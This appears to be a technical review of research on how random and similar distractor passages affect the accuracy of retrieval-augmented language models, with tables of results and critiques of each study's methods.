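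Two other 2024 papers also report that some noise can help. *Adversarial Databases Improve Success in Retrieval-based Large Language Models* reports higher accuracy with the Bible or random words as the database. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* sorts seven types of noise into beneficial and harmful groups.

Cuconasu and colleagues conjecture that the cause may lie in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token of the prompt influences the next word. A model's output can degenerate if it concentrates its attention on too few tokens, and they suggest that random text might prevent this. The retrieval figures also allow a simpler explanation, that the problem was in how Llama 2 replied rather than in the text it was given. The four Contriever passages contained an answer string for 48% of the questions, so the model was already failing to give most of the answers in its prompt.

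### A replication with other settings

In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) first repeated the experiments with the original settings and got nearly the same results. They then tried newer models, put the prompt in the chat format each model was trained on, allowed 100 tokens for the reply, and removed the five-token limit and the NO-RES option. The gold passage was always next to the question.

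| Model | Original prompt, gold alone | Original prompt, 14 random passages | Revised, gold alone | Revised, 14 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3 | 14.6% | 67.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Mistral | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon3 | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

With the revised settings, 14 random passages cost every model something, between 0.2 and 2.6 percentage points.

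Under the original prompt, about 74% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", and nearly all of those were wrong. Its very large gain came from random passages making these placeholders less common, not from better reading.

Llama 2 shows a similar problem with refusals. In the chat format, with 100 tokens and the original instruction, its accuracy rose from 54.7% with the gold passage alone to 68.9% with 14 random passages. Just over half of its errors with the gold passage alone contained NO-RES, although the answer was in the prompt. The gain disappeared when the instruction no longer offered NO-RES as an option.

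Mazuryk and colleagues also checked whether the noise effect came from compressing the models to 4-bit numbers, which Cuconasu and colleagues had done. They report that the effect persists at full precision. But the table's Llama 2 results under the original prompt, which are at full precision, are flat.

This accounts well for the gains with a gold passage in the prompt. It is unclear whether it also explains the 35% gain, because Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced that experiment only with the original settings. The scoring may also account for part of the general rise in accuracy, since a longer reply is more likely to contain a listed answer. That matters less when comparing two conditions with the same reply limit.

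Unwarranted refusals can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model that refuses too readily would look robust by Amiraz and colleagues' distracting-effect measure. A test that offers an abstention option should therefore also record how often the model abstains when given only the gold passage.

### Random documents, random chat and hard distractors

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, compared random and question-related text on a much wider set of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. Three test answering from retrieved documents, three test reasoning, three test alignment (including BBQ, which measures social bias) and two test tool use in simulated customer service.

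Each question appears in four conditions. One is clean, and the others add random documents, random chat or hard distractors. For the random conditions, Lee and colleagues sampled 100 documents or 20 chat histories per question. The hard distractors for the three retrieval datasets came with those datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for the other datasets, and a filter removed any that changed or revealed the answer.

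| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

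All seven models had their lowest average with hard distractors. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, so the sizes of the drops need careful interpretation. The last model's harmonic mean fell by 81% with hard distractors, largely because it scored 0.8 on the retail customer-service tasks. Its arithmetic mean fell by 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the arithmetic means are 80.2, 74.2, 67.3 and 57.0, so the order of the conditions stays the same.

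The contrast is sharper on the three retrieval datasets alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary average there was 79.0 in the clean condition, 77.0 with random documents, 77.5 with random chat and 44.8 with hard distractors. Its score on SealQA barely changed in any condition, so nearly all of the drop with hard distractors came from the other two datasets.

Random documents did more harm than hard distractors in 21 of the 77 combinations of model and dataset, but in only two of the 21 combinations that involve retrieval. The difference was large in one of those two. On MultihopRAG, whose questions need several documents, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 on clean input, 63.3 with hard distractors and 41.0 with random documents. No other model lost as much as ten points to random documents on that dataset, so the result may be specific to this model or to one run. Lee and colleagues don't explain it.

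The text of *Lost in the Noise* attributes two large drops on BBQ to random distractors, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, but its results table lists both under hard distractors. The two models scored 90.0 and 87.0 with random documents, and 84.0 and 85.0 with random chat. These smaller drops, of 4 to 10 points, are much weaker evidence that random text makes models more biased.

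Random chat did more damage on the retail tasks, where it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 74.8 to 40.0, while random documents left it at 70.4. One plausible reason is that chat logs contain requests, and a model may respond to an old request instead of the current one. Lee and colleagues put the distractors before the question partly because models tended to answer the last message they saw. Answering the wrong message is a failure to identify the task, so it is a poor measure of how a model treats misleading evidence.

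Lee and colleagues did not match the lengths of the three kinds of text. Random chat was the longest, which may explain some of its effect. But the hard distractors were shorter and still did more harm on average for every model, so greater length can't explain why they did the most harm.

They also calculated the cosine similarity between each question and its distractors and sorted the pairs into five bins. Accuracy fell and the models used more reasoning tokens as similarity increased across the bins. But the bins pool all three kinds of text. If random documents fill the low bins and hard distractors fill the high ones, the trend may only reflect the difference between the conditions. Plotting each kind of text separately would show whether similarity matters within each kind.

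### Borrowing distractors to match length and origin

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, designed a random condition that differs from the hard one as little as possible except in topic. They took 270 questions about 85 long documents, such as reports, papers and manuals. For each document, they searched for four others on a similar subject, each 10 to 40 pages long, and removed any that might contain an answer.

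In the random condition, each question gets distractors that Luo and colleagues had found for other questions, drawn from a pool of 339. Both conditions therefore contain documents from the same searches, with the same page limits and conversion to text, so a difference in accuracy should come mostly from the topic. If the hard condition used web PDFs and the random one used Wikipedia passages, the difference could come from the format. The source document also stays complete in every condition.

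| Model | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 borrowed | 4 hard | 4 borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

Hard distractors lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3.0 points more than borrowed ones with two documents (8 of 270 questions) and by 4.1 points more with four (11 of 270). The difference is statistically significant when the two-document and four-document results are pooled (p = 0.016). The other two models show no consistent gap. For each, borrowed documents did slightly more harm in one of the two comparisons.

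The statistical significance may be a little overstated. Questions about the same document share the same hard distractors, so the 270 results are not fully independent.

The prompts also differ somewhat in length. With two distractors, the median prompt had about 278,000 characters in the hard condition and 251,000 in the borrowed one. A rough calculation suggests that this difference matters little. Going from two borrowed documents to four added about 112,000 characters and lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 1.9 points. At that rate, an extra 28,000 characters would lower it by about half a point, much less than the 3.0-point gap.

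Two things probably explain why the effect is so much smaller than in NoisyBench. Luo and colleagues mostly used the source document's title or keywords to find similar documents, so a hard distractor may share the source's field without containing anything that looks like an answer. Some borrowed documents may also be related to the question by chance, which would narrow the gap. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a condition with truly unrelated documents. Anyone who borrows distractors should also recheck them for answers, because a document that doesn't answer one question may answer another.

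### Replacing filler with hard distractors

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao and colleagues keep the prompt at a fixed length and change only its contents. They start with a gold passage surrounded by weak text, either repeated filler or random Wikipedia passages, and replace a growing share of that weak text with the BM25 distractors described earlier. Each setting has 200 questions.

They explain the results through attention. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, then exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total. The margin Δ is the amount by which the gold passage's average logit exceeds that of some other text. If a share p of the distractor text is hard, the attention on the gold passage is

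$$\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c},\qquad a=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_e},\quad b=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_h}$$

Here T_d is the number of distractor tokens, Δₑ is the margin over weak text, Δₕ is the margin over hard distractors, and c covers the instructions and the question. When a and b are large, this simplifies to

$$\alpha(p)\approx\frac{1}{a}\cdot\frac{1}{1+p\left(e^{\Delta_e-\Delta_h}-1\right)}$$

The shape of the curve then depends only on the gap between the two margins. If the gap is 4, each hard token draws as much attention as about 55 weak ones, since e⁴ ≈ 54.6. Replacing a tenth of the weak text with hard text makes the second denominator 1 + 0.1 × 53.6 = 6.36, so attention on the gold passage falls to about 16% of its starting value. Replacing the other nine tenths lowers it only to about 2%.

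Gao and colleagues measured the gap between repeated filler and hard distractors in Llama-3.1-8B, using the small set of attention heads that find relevant text. The gap averaged 5.83 and shrank from 8.0 with 1% hard distractors to 4.1 with 90%.

The formula somewhat exaggerates the initial fall in attention because it counts the gold passage as a single token. If the passage has 125 tokens, a and b should each be 125 times smaller, and the simplification no longer holds well. With 128,000 distractor tokens and margins of 7 and 3, the first tenth would then cut attention by about 72% instead of 84%, so most of the loss still comes early.

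To see whether accuracy follows the same curve, Gao and colleagues use a drop ratio:

$$\text{drop ratio}=\frac{\text{accuracy at }0\%-\text{accuracy at }10\%}{\text{accuracy at }0\%-\text{accuracy at }100\%}$$

The percentages are shares of hard distractors. A steady decline would give 0.1, and the attention example with a gap of 4 gives 0.86. These ratios are for 128,000-token prompts that start with repeated filler, and are calculated from their accuracy figures.

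| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues' text gives 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, but in their data that value belongs to Llama-3.1-8B.)

Every ratio is above 0.1, so the early distractors account for a disproportionate share of the damage. Accuracy usually falls less abruptly than in the attention example, most obviously for the largest model. The "first drop" is also about 100 distractors, which is a tenth of such a prompt and ten times as many passages as a typical RAG system retrieves. When distractors filled 1% of the prompt, or about ten passages, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1.5 points on Natural Questions, which is within sampling error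 for 200 questions.

A filtering experiment by Gao and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the formula. One series of prompts began at 131,000 tokens with 80% hard distractors and 20% random passages, and they gradually removed the hard ones. The other series began with the opposite mixture, and they removed the random ones. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series. If random passages drew as little attention as filler, removing them should have barely improved accuracy.

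One explanation is that random passages compete for attention much more than repeated filler does. Gao and colleagues report margins only for filler, so those margins can't rule this out. Accuracy on prompts with a single kind of distractor, also at 128,000 tokens, supports this explanation for some models and question sets.

| Model and question set | Repeated filler | Random passages | Hard distractors |
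|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 70.0% | 49.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 68.5% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

In a prompt of repeated filler, the gold passage is the only real prose, so a model can find it without understanding the question. If the filler is replaced with random encyclopedia passages, the model has to work out which passage is relevant. The difference seems to matter much less in short prompts. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% on Natural Questions with filler and 88.5% with random passages. This is consistent with the small losses that Mazuryk and colleagues found with 14 passages.

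On HotpotQA, hard distractors did little more harm than random passages, perhaps because some of them are pieces of evidence that the answer filter failed to remove. The measured harm there therefore depends on the baseline. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 21 points lower with hard distractors than with repeated filler, but no lower than with random passages of the same total length.

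## How well similarity predicts a wrong answer

On HotpotQA, passages that BM25 ranked highly did little more harm than random ones, so a high similarity score does not guarantee a wrong answer. In a live system, a distractor causes an error only if the retriever returns it and the language model then falls for it. For one kind of distractor, averaged over questions,

$$P(\text{error})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{misled}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

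Similarity scores determine how often a retriever returns a distractor, but they may or may not predict how often that distractor misleads the model. Suppose a retriever returns one kind of distractor for 60% of questions, and it misleads the model on 5% of those, causing errors on 3% of all questions. The retriever returns another kind for only 10% of questions, but it misleads the model on 40% of those, causing errors on 4% of all questions.

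In *Sieve and Sage*, the passages that lowered accuracy did not always rank highly. On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions with 27 to 53 passages each, adversarial passages had an average rank of 26.5, while passages that conflict with the evidence averaged 3.0. Both kinds clearly lowered accuracy when they were in the prompt, but a system that puts only the top ten passages in the prompt would rarely include the adversarial ones.

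Distractors can also do harm mainly because the retriever selects them often. *MINTEval* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted extra sentences into bAbI, a set of short synthetic stories. Sentences from novels hurt a retrieval-based agent more than sentences in bAbI's own style, because the agent retrieved the novel sentences more often. The two kinds of sentences differed little in their effect on a model that read the whole text.

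### How models answered on the three grades

Wu and colleagues showed each model one irrelevant text at a time and let it keep its earlier answer, switch to the one the text suggested or say "I'm not sure". The table gives the share of PopQA questions on which a model switched to the wrong answer (the misrepresentation ratio) and the share on which it said it was unsure. All four models date from 2023, so the percentages are of historical interest.

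| Model | Switched: unrelated | Switched: partially related | Switched: related | Unsure: unrelated | Unsure: partially related | Unsure: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 15.3% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 72.3% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3% | 5.9% | 10.3% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2% | 85.1% | 83.5% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

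Llama2-7B does not follow this order here, but it does on EntityQuestions, where its switching rates are 57.3%, 62.3% and 68.4%. GPT-4 Turbo does not follow it on EntityQuestions, where its rates are 4.9%, 4.3% and 10.2%. Related text still caused the most switching in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

The "unsure" columns complicate this result. A model that neither switches nor says it is unsure has kept its own answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its answer on about 22% of questions with unrelated text and 49% with related text, so it did this more often with related text even though it also switched more often. Excluding the questions where it said it was unsure, its switching rate rose from 20% to 31%, a much smaller increase than the fourfold one in the table. The same calculation for Gemini Pro gives 21%, 14% and 19%, so its misrepresentation ratio doubled only because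 it said "I'm not sure" less often.

An unsure answer was often sensible. In a sample of 100 EntityQuestions items, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the unsure option 73 times when given unrelated text, and 57 of those replies included the explanation that the text gave no details about the question. In those 57 cases, the model identified the text as irrelevant but didn't answer from what it had learned in training.

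Wu and colleagues also compare grades rather than individual scores. They show that related text, on average, scores higher and misleads more, but they do not report whether higher-scoring passages within a grade mislead more often. The grades differ in other ways too, including who wrote the passages.

### The effect of naming the wrong answer

The multiple-choice format itself helps mislead the model, because one option is that Erving was born in Baltimore, a claim that does not appear in the distractors.

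To measure the effect of question format, Wu and colleagues gave each model three related distractors and one relevant passage, which the model had earlier written from memory. They then asked it to choose between options, judge whether the wrong answer was true or false, or reply freely.

| Question format, PopQA | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 5.5% | 42.4% |
| True or false | 3.3% | 20.4% |
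| Free reply | 2.7% | 14.1% |

Removing the answer options halved GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratio and reduced Llama2-7B's by two thirds. On the question about *The Man*, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to Gore Vidal when the options included his name but kept its own answer when it had no options to choose from.

The free-reply figure of 2.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo is approximate. A program based on the same model matched the free replies to the options, and it disagreed with human judges on 3% of 300 cases, so its error rate is about as large as the figure itself.

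Adding the relevant passage made more difference than changing the format. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer on 22.5% of questions when given only one related distractor, but on 1.7% when the relevant passage was added. For Llama2-7B, the share fell from 83.5% to 11.8%. The distractors may be unusually persuasive because the models wrote them themselves.

### Measuring distraction by abstention

Amiraz and colleagues define a passage's distracting effect as one minus the probability that the model abstains, which they can measure without answer options or an earlier answer. They place NO-RESPONSE after the question and read the probability that the model gives to the first token of that string. The model doesn't have to write anything, so scoring thousands of passages takes little compute.

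A known weakness of the measure is that it gives the same score to a model that the passage misled and to one that disobeyed the instruction and answered correctly from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank passages for the same question, because answering from memory should affect all of those scores alike.

The average distracting effect rises after reranking, and for every retrieval method tested, it is smaller for passages ranked lower. This is good evidence that a passage's position in the search results helps predict harm. However, part of the decline could come from answers that the filter missed, since these are most common near the top of the ranking.

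To check that the measure predicts real errors, they put one distractor in the prompt beside the gold passage for Natural Questions and averaged the results over both orders of the two passages. A "hard" distractor has a distracting effect above 0.8 on the model being tested, and a "weak" one has an effect below 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy with the gold passage alone | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
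|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5% | 4.4 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1% | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9% | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

Hard distractors lowered every model's accuracy more than weak ones did, with drops of 5.9 to 11.5 points. The measure therefore works, but the drops are far smaller than the scores would lead one to expect. A passage that draws an answer more than 80% of the time on its own changes the outcome for only about one question in ten when the gold passage is also present. Because the thresholds are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, some "hard" passages may belong to questions the model can answer from memory, which would make the drops smaller than those from truly misleading text.

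### Which sources of distractors mislead most

Amiraz and colleagues compared eight methods and found that standard retrieval with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage most often. Another method supplied a more distracting passage on about 48% of questions.

That 48% is less damaging to retrieval than it sounds, because the seven other methods would together win on about 88% of questions if all eight were equally good. Still, anyone who always takes the top-ranked surviving passage will miss a more distracting one on nearly half the questions.

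Among the written types, modal statements misled models most on average and related-topic passages misled them least. Wu and colleagues found that related text misleads most, but by "related" they mean text that ties the question's own subject to a wrong answer, as a modal statement does. A related-topic passage instead gives a fact about a similar entity, such as Moses Malone's birthplace. A likely explanation for both results is that a passage misleads when it offers a candidate answer for the right subject, not merely when it is on topic. Amiraz and colleagues give no similarity scores for the written passages, so we can't tell from their data whether the more misleading types would also rank higher.

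### Whether distraction belongs to the passage

Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect is intrinsic to a passage and depends little on the model. They cite high rank correlations between different models' scores. If they are right, a builder could score a passage once and reuse the score for any model.

Their examples support only part of this claim. The table shows the distracting effect of four of their passages: the later *One Piece* dub, the "popular misconception" about *Smokey and the Bandit II*, the false lead to Ronsard, and the 1987 Porsche.

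| Model | *One Piece* | *Smokey and the Bandit II* | Ronsard | Porsche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

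The *One Piece* passage misled every model, but the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scored 1.00 on two 3-billion-parameter models and 0.04 on the 70-billion-parameter model. Size can't fully explain such differences, because the Ronsard passage misled Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on the smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

Amiraz and colleagues found that Falcon-3-3B often answers when instructed to abstain, so its scores of 1.00 may reflect this tendency more than the passages' distracting effect. But the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage also scores 1.00 with Qwen-2.5-3B, so the contrast with the 70B model doesn't depend on Falcon.

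Scores can differ this much and still have a high rank correlation, because rank correlation depends only on their order. Amiraz and colleagues print scores for eight passages, including these four. Across the eight, the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B is about 0.85, yet four of the eight score above 0.2 on the 8B model and only one does on the 70B model.

One model's scores are a reasonable way to choose candidate distractors for testing another model, but they can't replace the second model's own results. Distractors chosen because they were hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

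### Training on hard distractors

If distractors cause errors, training models on them might help. Amiraz and colleagues trained two Llama models on 800 Natural Questions items, each with five passages. One version of the training used the top retrieved passages, another used the top reranked passages, and the third, "hard" version used the most distracting passages from all eight methods, with a relevant passage included half of the time.

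The largest gains came on prompts with no relevant passage, where hard training beat the best alternative by 5.3 to 16.1 points for the 3B model and by 3.6 to 11.0 points for the 8B model, depending on the question set. The prompt did not give models the option to abstain, so a correct answer had to come from parametric memory. The training rewarded models for answering when the passages lacked the answer, which counts as a failure under the distracting effect.

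Gains in overall accuracy were smaller. They ranged from 2.1 to 7.6 points for the 3B model and from −0.8 to 2.6 for the 8B model. The test sets mixed equal numbers of prompts with retrieved, reranked and hard passages, and the breakdown for the 8B model shows where its gains came from:

| Question set | Trained on | Retrieved prompts | Reranked prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Reranked passages | 53.6% | 55.9% | 39.1% |
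| Natural Questions | Hard passages | 51.8% | 50.8% | 47.6% |
| PopQA | Reranked passages | 55.6% | 59.3% | 44.0% |
| PopQA | Hard passages | 52.4% | 54.8% | 46.7% |
| TriviaQA | Reranked passages | 85.4% | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| TriviaQA | Hard passages | 83.6% | 85.8% | 79.2% |

Hard training slightly lowered the 8B model's score on the retrieved and reranked prompts, which are what an ordinary RAG system would produce. It also lowered the score on WebQuestions, by less than half a point. The 3B model improved on these prompts for TriviaQA and WebQuestions, but not for the other two datasets.

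The comparison also doesn't show whether the difficulty of the passages mattered. Half of the hard training examples had no relevant passage by design. Only about 21% of the retrieved Natural Questions prompts in the test set lacked one, and the share in the retrieved training set was probably similar. The hard version therefore had much more training in answering without a relevant passage. A fairer experiment would give every version the same share of such prompts and vary only how distracting the passages are.

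Wu and colleagues ran a smaller test on a version of Llama2-13B that other researchers had trained to withstand irrelevant text. On 100 questions with related distractors, its misrepresentation ratio was 25%, compared with 61% for the model without that training.

Instructions helped much less. With five distractors and two relevant passages in the prompt, telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore irrelevant information made little difference, while giving it worked examples or asking it to think step by step made it abandon its own answer more often. Asked who founded Åkerö Castle and told to think step by step, it concluded that Wrangel did because he was involved in many Swedish estates. Without the step-by-step request, it kept its own answer, Axel Oxenstierna. The misrepresentation ratio counts this as a success, although that answer is also wrong.

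### Similar names and similar formats

The attention scores that a language model gives to passages need not agree with the retriever's similarity scores. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, work out what follows if the evidence has a limited attention score and N competing distractors have random ones. They assume that the distractors' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Accuracy then has an upper limit:

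$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

a₀ is the accuracy when the evidence gets too little attention, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and b is the score that a single distractor needs to crowd out the evidence. If a₀ is zero and b is three standard deviations, the limit is 99% with 10 distractors, 87% with 100 and 26% with 1,000. N includes only distractors that seriously compete with the evidence, so a long prompt full of easily dismissed text may have a small N.

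The formula is a rough guide. The attention scores that Ghaffari and colleagues measured in Gemma-3-4B did not follow a normal distribution. In a test of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 100% with 100 surrounding sentences to 80% with 300, and stayed there up to 1,000. Each figure comes from ten trials, so the drop is two errors.

A larger experiment varied the kind of distractor and kept the prompt at 300 records, or about 20,000 tokens. One question asks for Stannis Baratheon's castle in *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and only one record gives the answer, Dragonstone. The other 299 records are all distractors of one kind. The last two kinds in the table have the same sentence pattern as the record with the answer.

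| Distractor records | Overlap with the gold name | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on unrelated objects | 0.004 | 100% | 100% |
| Other facts from the same fictional world | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| Castles of characters with different names | 0.010 | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| Castles of characters with the same surname | 0.317 | 100% | 98.3% |

Overlap is the share of three-letter sequences two names have in common. Records about Robert or Renly Baratheon barely hurt either model, although their names have by far the most overlap with the right one. Records with the same pattern and different names did more harm, the opposite of what name similarity would predict.

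This reversal is based on few errors. Claude made four errors in 36 answers with different names and none in 32 with the same surname, a gap that chance would produce about one time in eight. The analysis excludes about a third of Claude's calls, which failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 made two errors in one condition and one in the other, and each time it cited the right record but gave the wrong answer.

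The design may also explain the result. Few fictional families have 299 members, so the records with a shared surname presumably repeat a handful of names, which could make the gold record stand out. Nobody scored these records with a retriever, so the experiment shows that similar names need not cause errors but doesn't test whether retrieval similarity predicts them.

A follow-up tested whether Gemma-3-4B could find a secret code among 50 other sentences, some of which were decoys that repeated the true sentence with a different number. One or two decoys appeared to be enough to ruin accuracy, but if only the number differs, nothing in the text identifies the true code. The table compares the results, from 15 trials each, with the success rate of a reader who picks one of the matching sentences at random.

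| Decoys | Gemma-3-4B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The two columns are close enough that guessing explains most of the decline. These are the unfair pairs that Tao and colleagues warn against. When the decoys had a distinguishing label, such as "backup code", Gemma made no errors.

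### Tasks that react differently

The harm from similar text also depends on the task. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, gave five open-weight models 200 problems of each of three types. Each prompt contained one target problem and nine others (four for analogies). The other problems shared the target's subject matter in one condition and differed from it in the other.

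| Task | Dissimilar distractors | Similar distractors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 87.8% | 79.7% | −8.1 |
| Analogies with a hidden rule | 52.3% | 21.0% | −31.3 |
| Following a chain of five steps | 93.8% | 97.8% | +4.0 |

In the chain task, the question names an entity that appears only in the target chain, so the model can find the right chain whatever text surrounds it. In the arithmetic task, a similar distractor may be about the same person but mention cookies instead of scones.

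The analogy result may also be partly due to an unfair test. Each problem pairs words with short codes, and the model has to infer how one code turns into the other, for example by adding an exclamation mark. The similar distractors pair the same kinds of things, such as states and cities, under a different rule. The prompt specifies only that the new pair follows "the same pattern", which seems to leave even a careful reader unsure which rule applies.

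A second experiment by Gupta and colleagues is closer to RAG. They placed a passage from a legal contract among passages from other contracts, chosen at random or as the target's nearest neighbors by embedding. They did the same with whole scientific papers. They scored the models by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The table shows how many points the models lost when nearest neighbors replaced the random distractors.

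| Model | Contracts: 4 distractors | 19 | 49 | Papers: 2 distractors | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.0 | 14.1 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.5 | 11.6 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | −0.5 |

Embedding similarity predicted harm in 23 of the 24 comparisons, with the number of distractors held constant. For the two closed models, the effect was two to four times as large on contracts, perhaps because contracts repeat standard clauses that look like answers. However, this was each distractor's similarity to the gold text, whereas a retriever uses similarity to the question, and a passage can be close to one but not the other.

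These comparisons are between the nearest texts and random or distant ones. Similarity may predict errors much less well among texts that a retriever has already ranked first. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) describes a system that retrieves old reports to help a model describe new chest X-rays. In about three quarters of 100 cases, retrieval led the model to report a finding that the image didn't support. The top similarity score averaged 0.944 in those cases and 0.941 in the rest. The error rates were 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%, from the least to the most similar quarter of cases.

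All the top scores lay between 0.860 and 0.979, so there was little variation to base a prediction on. Any list of top results has a similarly limited range, because the retriever has already removed the passages with low scores. This could also explain why Lee and colleagues' similarity bins, which run from random documents to hard distractors, show a clearer trend than these X-ray cases. A test builder still has to run the model on each of ten retrieved passages to find out which is the most misleading.
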